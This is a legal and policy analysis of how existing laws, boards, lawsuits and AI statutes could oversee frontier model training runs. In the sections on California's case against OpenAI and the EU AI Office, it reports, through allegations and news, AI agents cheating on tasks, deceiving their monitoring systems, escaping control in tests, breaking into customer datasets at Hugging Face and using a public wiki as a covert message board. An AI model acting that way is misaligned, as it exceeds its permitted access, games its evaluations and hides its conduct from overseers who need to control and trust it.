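In 2025 the Chinese government published draft measures specifically for AI. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes a requirement that technology companies, universities and others that create AI models set up a committee, or hire an outside one, to confirm that the technology doesn't endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. Ten government departments adopted a final trial version on 20 March 2026 and published it on 2 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's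 *China*. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* reports that the science and industry ministries lead the work.

China's final AI ethics measures single out models that can shape public opinion, and systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect users' behaviour or health (Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*). A general-purpose chatbot plausibly belongs in the first group. A Chinese company training such a model in China could therefore need a review by its own committee and another by outside experts, even without a government grant and regardless of the training run's size. The rules cover developing a model as well as selling it, so the reviewers could in principle act before training.

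It is hard to tell from outside how strictly the committees act, since the developer sets up or hires the one that makes the first decision. A committee that rarely refused anything would still comply with the rules as written. Committees may also pay more attention to the political part of the standard than to dangerous abilities, because a company has more to fear from a chatbot that offends the authorities than from one that can provide dangerous information about virology. The measures are good evidence that a government can impose ethics review on companies, but there is not yet good evidence that this review changes how companies train models.

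### An AI board modelled on biosafety committees

American funders could create something similar for the institutions they support. The closest model is the biosafety committee, and the case for copying it has four premises.

1. A trained model can harm people outside the institution that made it, as an altered microbe can.
2. No existing board examines that risk before the institution trains or publishes a model.
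3. Funders can require an institution to set up a board for all work of a certain kind, whoever pays for it.
4. The board would prevent enough harm to justify its costs.

The second premise is true of most American universities, and NIH's long use of its guidelines supports the third. The first is true of some models but doubtful for many that universities train. The university run, for example, is much smaller than the run that produced GPT-4 , a 2023 model. If people can already download stronger models, publishing a model of that size adds little danger. A board that reviewed every language model would therefore waste most of its time.

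A model's likely hazard would be a better trigger for review. The board could examine models trained on large collections of pathogen data and models that might have more dangerous abilities than those already available. A single member could approve routine projects, as NIH's draft allows for low-risk biology, and the board could send the most worrying ones to a national body. When approving a project, the board could set terms on who may access the checkpoints, which tests the team must run, and which results would require the team to stop.

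The comparison with biology is weakest after training ends. A biosafety committee can require a laboratory to keep a dangerous microbe in a sealed room for as long as the microbe exists. Academics who train an open model intend to release it publicly, and they can't take it back afterwards. The board's most important decision would be whether to allow publication, which biosafety committees don't usually control.

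Universities may not have people able to do this. Stanford's panel covered many disciplines but mostly discussed social harms, and few professors have tested whether a model can help with weapons. Small universities would have the most trouble, but they could share a board, as the Common Rule already requires for most research that involves several US institutions. A shared board would suit a consortium well and could hire consultants. A national body with access to classified tests would still have to judge the few hardest cases.

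Review could cause serious delays if it followed the timetable of the federal body for dual-use biology, which may take 90 days, twice as long as the university training run itself. Stanford avoids much of the delay by reviewing projects after merit review but before funds are released. An AI board could do the same, then approve a whole training programme for a year or more so that researchers wouldn't need new approval for every change. It would have to review the programme again if a checkpoint did much better than expected on a dangerous task.

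Academic freedom is harder to protect. The Common Rule stops IRBs from considering long-range effects partly because almost any research on politics, crime or sex might have effects that somebody dislikes. A board with a general mandate to prevent harm to society could become a censor. Stanford's panel limits this danger by advising instead of deciding. A board with a veto would need a mandate confined to a short list of severe harms, such as help with mass-casualty weapons. This would exclude many of the harms that Stanford's panel discusses, but that is a reasonable limit on a board that can refuse projects.

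Board members may also go easy on colleagues, and the university wants the grant and the prestige. NIH's draft addresses these conflicts of interest by excluding members from decisions on their own projects, requiring two outside members, and publishing minutes. These rules help, but the federal government apparently considers them insufficient for the most dangerous biology, since it added an independent national body and random audits. A credible AI board would need those two additions as well.

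The plan's reliance on federal grants limits it more than any of these objections do. A grant condition can cover a university's privately funded projects, although a court would scrutinize it more closely than a condition on the funded project alone. But a grant condition can't cover a company that takes no grants. The board would therefore mostly review institutions that train smaller models, and a university scientist with a dangerous project could move it to a start-up.

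### The fundamental research exclusion

A board that could block publication might also change how export law treats a university. Section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion matters before publication, while foreign students and staff are working with the code and weights.

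The exclusion comes from a Cold War dispute. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from open science. In 1982, the Defense Department's objections led scientists to withdraw more than a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson then concluded that universities accounted for very little of the harmful leakage and that openness helped American science stay ahead.

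President Reagan largely adopted this view in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive kept the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research at universities, the government was to classify the work. National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed the policy in November 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks.

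The exclusion does not distinguish between a paper and a working model, but the reasoning of 1985 fits open models somewhat less well. A physics paper helps only readers who have the skill and equipment to use it, while anyone with enough chips can run published weights. However, publication lets outside researchers find a model's faults, and the argument that openness speeds up American science applies to AI as well.

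The exclusion doesn't cover physical goods such as chips, or controlled technology that someone else supplies for the research. A sponsor may briefly review results to protect patents or its own confidential information. But if the consortium let a funder block publication for national security reasons, it could lose the exclusion, and showing a checkpoint to a foreign doctoral student might then count as an export.

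The practical burden would be small for now, because BIS no longer has a control list entry for model weights and most unlisted technology can go to most countries without a licence. It would grow if BIS created a new entry that covered the model. A funder could reduce the risk by settling its security conditions before the project starts and by requiring tests without reserving a veto over the results.

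### The university run from application to release

Suppose the consortium consists of American public universities, and a state owns the supercomputer. The researchers first apply for computing time, and perhaps for an NSF grant to pay their staff. The supercomputing centre's reviewers judge the project's scientific merit. If the researchers apply for a federal grant, NSF's reviewers and possibly a political appointee will also review the project. Any of them could ask for a safety plan, but no general rule requires one. If the state pays for everything, no federal funder sees the application.

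The universities then decide whether their own boards have a role. An IRB would probably conclude that training on public text is not human-subjects research. The biosafety committee would have nothing to review because the project uses no DNA or other biological material. The dual-use rules don't apply to an ordinary language model either. If the team added a large collection of viral genomes to the training data to make the model better at biology, the lead researcher might have to sign a statement about the project but could still train the model.

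No research board follows the 45 days of training or sees a checkpoint, so only the computing centre can watch the run. During post-training, the team pays people to rate the model's answers, and an IRB gets involved only if the researchers also want to study the raters.

The boards have more to review once the team starts testing the model. A trial with volunteers needs an IRB's approval. Biologists who want to check one of the model's designs by making an altered virus need approval from the biosafety committee, and they also need dual-use review if the design might make the virus more dangerous. A team that only asks the model written questions needs none of these reviews.

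Finally, the consortium publishes the weights, data and code. Export law doesn't apply to them once they are public, and no board has to approve the release. Several institutions with experienced reviewers handled the project, but none was required to ask whether the model was dangerous. A funder could require a review of the model's dangers before the next project starts by adding a few lines to its grant terms. The requirement would be easy to enforce because the team can't start without the money or the machine.

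The company run never reaches this process because the developer pays for it from revenue and investment, which leaves no grant for a funder to withhold. The internal run doesn't involve a grant either. The company run's cost of about $830 million is more than twelve times the combined value of all the grants that Stanford's panel had reviewed by late 2024. In the overseas run, American grant terms would matter only if the foreign developer wanted American research money.

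A federal agency could try to copy the breadth of NIH's draft by requiring any company that accepts a research grant to submit all its large training runs to a board for review. A frontier developer with a small grant, such as one for medical AI, would almost certainly give up the grant to avoid that review.

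## Consumer, privacy, copyright and securities law

Laws that protect consumers, personal data, authors, investors and competition apply even to a developer that owns its chips and takes no public money. However, legislators did not write these laws to control dangerous AI, and most of them are enforced only after something has gone wrong.

| Area of law | Whom it protects | Effect on training so far |
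|---|---|---|
| Privacy | People whose data a company uses | Meta and X stopped training on some users' posts |
| Copyright | Authors and publishers | Developers became more careful about where they get books |
| Consumer protection | Customers and the public | Companies deleted some small models, and investigators learned of unreported accidents |
| Securities | Investors | A developer published some facts about its use of AI |
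| Antitrust | Customers of competing companies | Developers have a reason not to agree on a slower pace |

### Privacy orders against Meta and X

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as people's consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs their rights. National regulators can ban a use of data that breaks the rules, so they can order a developer to stop training on that data.

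In 2024 Meta told its European users that it would start training AI models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 26 June. The campaign group noyb complained to eleven national regulators. On 14 June Meta postponed the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main EU privacy regulator. In August the commission went to the Irish High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. X agreed within days to stop using posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that promise permanent.

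On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection regulator ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. It lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta promised clearer notices and an easier way to object, but kept the ban on using children's data.

None of this stopped a frontier training run. xAI released Grok-2 five days after X's first promise to the Irish court, and Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, before it started using European posts. A developer that cannot use some posts can train on other text, and a run like the company run uses 100 trillion tokens.

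The law has since become more favourable to developers. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that a legitimate interest can justify training if the developer passes the balancing test. A German court refused to block Meta's plan in May 2025, and Meta began using European posts a few days later, after giving users a chance to object. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the legitimate-interest basis for AI into the GDPR.

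The same 2024 opinion said that a regulator could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully. Erasing a model that cost $830 million to train would be a drastic penalty, and the regulator would have to show that nothing milder was enough. The order would have to be based on how the developer obtained and used people's data, so the regulator could not have a model erased for being good at designing viruses.

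### Copyright and the choice of training data

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test to the training of language models. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that the company had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm. He warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, since a flood of machine-written books could ruin the market for those written by people.

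In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defence for training a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so the decision doesn't settle the law for frontier models.

Anthropic paid $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the claims over its pirated library. The total is nearly twice the cost of the company run. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models, and the settlement gave it no licence for future training. The settlement gives developers a reason to buy or license books instead of downloading pirated ones, which affects the cost of the data much more than it affects the size of the run.

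Other writers are seeking more than the settlement offers. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, opted out and joined a suit against six AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*. In June 2026, more than a hundred authors who had also opted out sued Anthropic over nearly 500 works. They want up to $150,000 for each work, according to an announcement carried by the local news site Eagle Country. The maximum award would be about $75 million, or 9% of the cost of the company run.

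An injunction could affect training more directly. Law360's *3 Suits Say Meta, Anthropic Pirating Books In AI 'Arms Race'* describes claims by publishers and the novelist Scott Turow, who seek orders that could bar both companies from training on their works. A developer could comply by leaving those works out of its next training run. But if a court found that the model itself was an infringing copy, it could order the model destroyed under the Copyright Act.

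Copyright is a poor way to control dangerous knowledge because it protects how an author expresses a fact, not the fact itself. If a court made a developer remove a virology textbook from its training data, the model could learn the same biology from other texts. A developer could also license all its training data and still train a model that helps people make weapons.

Copyright and privacy can nevertheless shape a whole dataset. The Apertus team, whose model is the basis for the university run, used only openly available data, filtered out personal information, and honored websites' opt-outs from AI crawling, including those made after the data was collected. These precautions had little to do with how dangerous the model might be.

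### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important.

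*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the FTC could repeat its approach to data security. The agency sued companies that had failed to protect customers' data properly, and most of them settled by agreeing to specific security measures and outside audits. The FTC could similarly argue that selling a model developed without proper safety practices is unfair. It would not have to wait for an injury, because "likely" harm is enough, and it can sometimes act against a company that supplied the means for someone else's deception. A series of settlements might work a little like a licensing regime, though the paper treats this as a stopgap.

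Courts have partly supported the FTC's data security campaign. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit let the agency treat careless security as an unfair practice. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a reasonably designed security programme because it did not specify what the company had to do. An order to "train models safely" would have the same defect. Courts would be more likely to uphold specific instructions, such as keeping test agents off the internet and recording what they do.

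The FTC has already made companies delete models. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built from customers' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms derived from data collected from children without their parents' consent. In both cases the companies had obtained or used the data improperly, and the models cost far less to replace than a frontier model would. The cases are good precedents for deleting a model trained on misused data, but they offer weak support for deleting one because of what it can do.

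Section 6(b) of the FTC Act may be more useful to officials who mainly want information. It lets the agency study an industry by demanding confidential business information, even from companies it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the FTC used it to question OpenAI, Anthropic and three large cloud companies about their partnerships. A study of planned training runs would be a fairly natural next step. Section 6(b) also has no expiry date, unlike section 705 of the Defense Production Act. But it probably wouldn't cover the university run, since the FTC generally has no power over non-profit or state universities.

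The survey noted in 2024 that the FTC had shown little interest in broader AI safety work, and that commentators considered its unfairness power an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development. But in September 2026 the agency confirmed an investigation of AI companies, and on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, according to earlier reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

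### Florida's request to stop OpenAI's development

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC by asking judges to restrict development. On 1 June 2026, Florida's James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims. He is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which argues that "no law has an AI exemption", says the suit also asks the court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care to Florida consumers.

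Florida and OpenAI spent part of the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. Florida accused OpenAI of raising "frivolous" arguments to cause delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). By 28 September the case was before a state court in Highlands County, where Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary injunction, News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports. The motion sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval, which would amount to a licensing requirement for one company.

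The motion was still pending in mid-November, more than six weeks later. In that period, a developer at a site as large as Colossus 2 could have completed the company run three times.

The motion can't have caused OpenAI's pause in training that autumn. Downing (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, reports that OpenAI had already paused work on its most capable models the week before. It had also slowed down in August, a decision it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

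OpenAI delayed frontier training voluntarily. Florida's June lawsuit may have added to the pressure, since continuing after a known accident would look worse in court. But the accident and alarming test results explain the timing better than any legal claim.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July break-in. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

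Bonta's claims extend to how OpenAI developed its models. He alleges that the company "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" that cheat on tasks and deceive the systems monitoring them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He says the company's promises about safety were deceptive and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

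Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents of agents escaping its control in tests, but admitted to more than 80 when investigators asked. If the allegation is correct, a consumer protection subpoena can uncover incidents at a developer that voluntary reporting leaves out.

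The state is seeking restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, and court orders to end the alleged practices and the nuisance. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, the cost of two hours of the company training run. The state could claim far more for deception, because courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties on that basis against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

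An order about safeguards would matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test machines, monitor its agents and report accidents, and could make further training depend on those steps. Deception is the easier claim for the state because Bonta can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records, but OpenAI could cure the deception by correcting the statements. He will probably need to win on unfairness or nuisance to change how OpenAI trains models.

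Nuisance is the less predictable of the two. California courts made former manufacturers of lead paint help clean up old houses because they had promoted the paint for home use while knowing it was poisonous, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. Bonta can point to an attack on a third party, so his case is firmer than one based only on predictions. OpenAI can answer that it has fixed the weaknesses that allowed the attack.

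### The nonprofits' request for a general halt

Four days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a broader case in the same court. The nonprofits want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They cite the companies' warnings, including Dario Amodei's statement that there is a one in four chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly".

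The complaint lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful. Two concern efforts to build self-improving AI systems and artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. The complaint also alleges a public nuisance.

Since voters tightened California's Unfair Competition Law in 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. That argument has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association, as long as the spending was not just preparation for the lawsuit.

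Winning on the merits would be harder. To show that a practice is unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law, a plaintiff normally has to identify another law that it violates. A law against hacking could serve, but no general statute bans research on self-improving AI. The nonprofits could instead argue that the research is unfair. A judge would then have to decide whether the benefits of frontier AI outweigh its risks, and California courts may decline to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy that belong to the legislature or an agency.

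The executives' warnings help show that the companies knew of the risks, but they are weak evidence about any particular training run. Amodei's estimate covers the whole future of AI, so a judge couldn't use it to determine which run would cause harm, or whether stopping five companies would prevent that harm when others could continue. A court therefore seems very unlikely to order a general halt. The nonprofits have a better chance of winning narrower orders about systems that have already attacked someone. Bot Mutiny found no reported ruling in the case as of 13 November.

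### Whether courts could require care in training

Florida's claim about a duty of care suggests a more modest way for courts to oversee training, one that would not require a ban on frontier development or a licensing system. Judges would decide in each case whether a developer had been careless, and other companies would adjust. The argument has four premises.

1. A business must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to others.
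2. Decisions made during training and testing can cause such injury.
3. Developers can foresee it, because accidents have happened and their own reports describe the risks.
4. Courts can tell careful training from careless training well enough to order improvements.

The July attack supports the second premise for testing and, less directly, for training. The third premise is now hard to deny for hacking by AI agents, though not for every imagined danger. OpenAI's reply that all major labs have the same problem would not necessarily help it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs had radios. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

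The fourth premise is the weakest. Judges could assess whether a company isolated its test machines, because computer security has recognised standards. They would find it much harder to decide whether the company should have chosen different rewards for reinforcement learning. Experts disagree about what would make a model safer, and juries in Florida and California might reach different answers.

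Negligence law also normally requires an injury, so it would work mainly by deterrence. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. This works for moderate harms, such as stolen data. The threat of damages adds little if an accident could cost more than the company is worth, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody able to pay. Courts could plausibly require better containment and monitoring, but they are a poor substitute for an official who can review a training run before it starts.

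### What a listed developer must disclose

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about significant risks, first in a registration statement and then in regular reports. The duty depends on whether information is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely the event is and how large its effect would be.

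Anthropic became subject to these rules when it went public in November 2026, and its filings contain some facts that would interest a safety regulator. In its October filing, the company said that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic has suggested that reports on AI development include a similar figure, the share of AI research that AI performs. In a November filing, it disclosed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

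These figures also show why a company's accounts might not identify a training run separately. The company run would cost about 5% of that quarter's revenue and less than 0.1% of the commitments, so a developer could reasonably conclude that investors don't need a separate description of it.

Materiality depends on what matters to investors, which can differ from what matters for public safety. Suppose tests show that an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer adds a filter before any customer notices. Investors may lose nothing, though the public would have good reason to want to know. A fall in subscription growth matters greatly to investors but endangers nobody. Harm to outsiders becomes material mainly when it could cost the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

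Disclosure law leaves other gaps. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a company's silence violates the main securities anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission checks whether a company has described its business properly, not whether the business is safe. A developer that warns its models might cause catastrophic harm can therefore comply with disclosure law while continuing to train them.

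### Agreements to slow down

Antitrust law can make oversight harder. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals that agree to produce less usually violate it. A developer may decide on its own to train more slowly, but if several agree to do so, their customers can argue that they are paying for worse products than competition would have given them.

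Four subscribers to AI services made that argument in a proposed class action filed against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on 18 September 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the alleged deal largely took shape on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him.

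The subscribers may have trouble proving that the companies made a deal. The Supreme Court requires more evidence than similar behaviour by competitors, and public support for a general idea doesn't commit a company to a particular limit. If the companies had met privately and set a maximum size for training runs, the subscribers' case would be much stronger.

A safety motive would not necessarily make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful. Agreements about research can also be illegal. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government suit that accused them of jointly holding back pollution controls. Developers could more easily defend a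 shared security standard or test, because each could still compete on everything else.

Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a sponsor of the compulsory testing bill, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The president could protect an agreement by approving it under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Without that protection, a company's lawyers have good reason to advise against any promise to a competitor to train less.

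### The internal run

The internal run has no customers, so laws written to protect customers are hard to apply to it. The FTC would have to show that a model consumers can't use is likely to injure them. It could cite the July attack, in which agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to five customer datasets at Hugging Face. That evidence would be persuasive against a developer whose agents had internet access and poor monitoring, but much less so against one that had isolated its machines properly.

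California's law fits this run better, because it applies to any business practice and a nuisance can harm people who have no dealings with the company. The state's case against OpenAI is largely about models in testing, so a victory would show that a developer can be liable before it releases anything. A deception claim is also possible if the company has falsely told the public that it contains its internal models. If it has said nothing about containment, there is no false statement to support the claim.

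Privacy, copyright and securities laws apply only under conditions that may not be met. Privacy rules apply if the company uses customers' conversations for reinforcement learning, but much of the training material may be the model's own attempts at tasks. Copyright holders would then also have fewer grounds for complaint. A listed company might have to disclose the model if it changed the outlook for the business, but probably not how the model could be misused.

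A state attorney general would have little reason to send a subpoena unless there was an accident or an informant came forward. The FTC can ask questions under section 6(b) without suspecting wrongdoing, so it could learn about the run during training if it thought to ask about models that nobody outside the company can use.

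## AI statutes that already mention training

The EU, California, New York and South Korea have laws that single out AI models by the amount of computation used in training. Officials who apply these laws don't have to argue that a model is an export, a defence supply or a defective product. Widening one of these laws may therefore be simpler than stretching an older one, if its duties start early enough to affect a training run.

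| Law | Threshold | First moment of duty | Power to stop a run | Treatment of universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for the strictest rules | When the developer learns that its model will cross the threshold | None, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn from sale | No general exemption, but pure research is excluded |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Start of training | None | No exemption |
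| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Before development in New York | None, apart from fines for not registering | Academic research in New York is exempt |
| China's generative AI rules | None | Choice of training data, then a filing before public launch | None specific to training | Exempt unless they serve the public |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, with other criteria | Unclear, since risk duties cover the model's whole life | Possibly, through an order to correct a violation | No general exemption |

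### The EU's duty to give notice

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come from the most capable models and could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk because of its test results or number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new statute.

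The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the 10^25 FLOP threshold is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". *Recital 112*, part of the preamble and reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes a lot of planning and that developers allocate computing power in advance. A company that has reserved the chips for a training run above the threshold already knows that it will cross it, so it should give notice before the run starts.

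The words about future crossings make a large practical difference. The company run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 3 of 174, so a two-week deadline counted from that moment would fall on about day 17. On a site as large as Colossus 2, the same run would pass the threshold in under five hours and finish before the two weeks were over.

The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It doesn't have to include a safety plan, and the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the risks, test their models, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines apply the Act's duties from the start of pre-training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

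The voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, is more specific than the Act itself. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the code's rule that signatories should "only proceed with the development" of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. This rule sets a condition on training, although the developer is the first to judge what is acceptable.

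### How far the EU rules apply before release

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act appears to contradict the duty to give notice of a planned training run, because it excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. If the exclusion covered everything before release, a developer would never have to give that notice.

That reading would make the words "will be met" almost redundant. They could still apply to a model already on sale that was about to cross the threshold through further training, but the preamble is clearly about planning the original run. It makes more sense to read the notice and risk duties as preparation for the EU market. A developer has to prepare during training if it intends to sell its model there, and is otherwise not subject to the Act.

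This interpretation leaves a gap, because a developer can say that it hasn't decided whether to sell the model in Europe. If it decides after training, the Commission may not hear about the run until it is over.

The European Commission's strongest powers also apply late. *Article 93* lets it request measures to reduce risk, restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn or recalled, but does not let it halt training. The Commission could perhaps request a pause in the further training of a model already on sale, as a way to reduce risk, but only after an evaluation had raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also make a developer's promises legally binding. These could include an offer to stop training at a certain test result, as Jakub Pachocki has proposed that developers do.

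The Act has an advantage over US chip rules for the overseas run because it covers developers wherever they are established. A French developer that trains in Norway needs no American licence for its chips, but it has to notify the Commission if it intends to sell the model in the EU. A Chinese developer with the same plans would also have to notify the Commission.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

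The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, nearly twice the cost of the company run. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

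The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their risk duties. More than 30 companies received requests, and Cornelißen reports that most of them were not yet in informal contact with the office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients.

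In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI developers should "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. These steps all concerned existing models, and none was a fine or a recall.

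The office's capacity is doubtful. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. The office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, which should help it find out about accidents sooner. A team of 36 could read the notices for all the frontier runs in a year, but it could not examine many checkpoints closely.

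### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a run and intends to use that many (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting training into smaller runs.

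Most of the duties fall on large developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights, and decide whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escaping control.

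A company is covered from the day it starts the training run, so it needs a framework by then. But it doesn't have to tell California that the run has started. The law requires a public report on a new model only when the company releases it.

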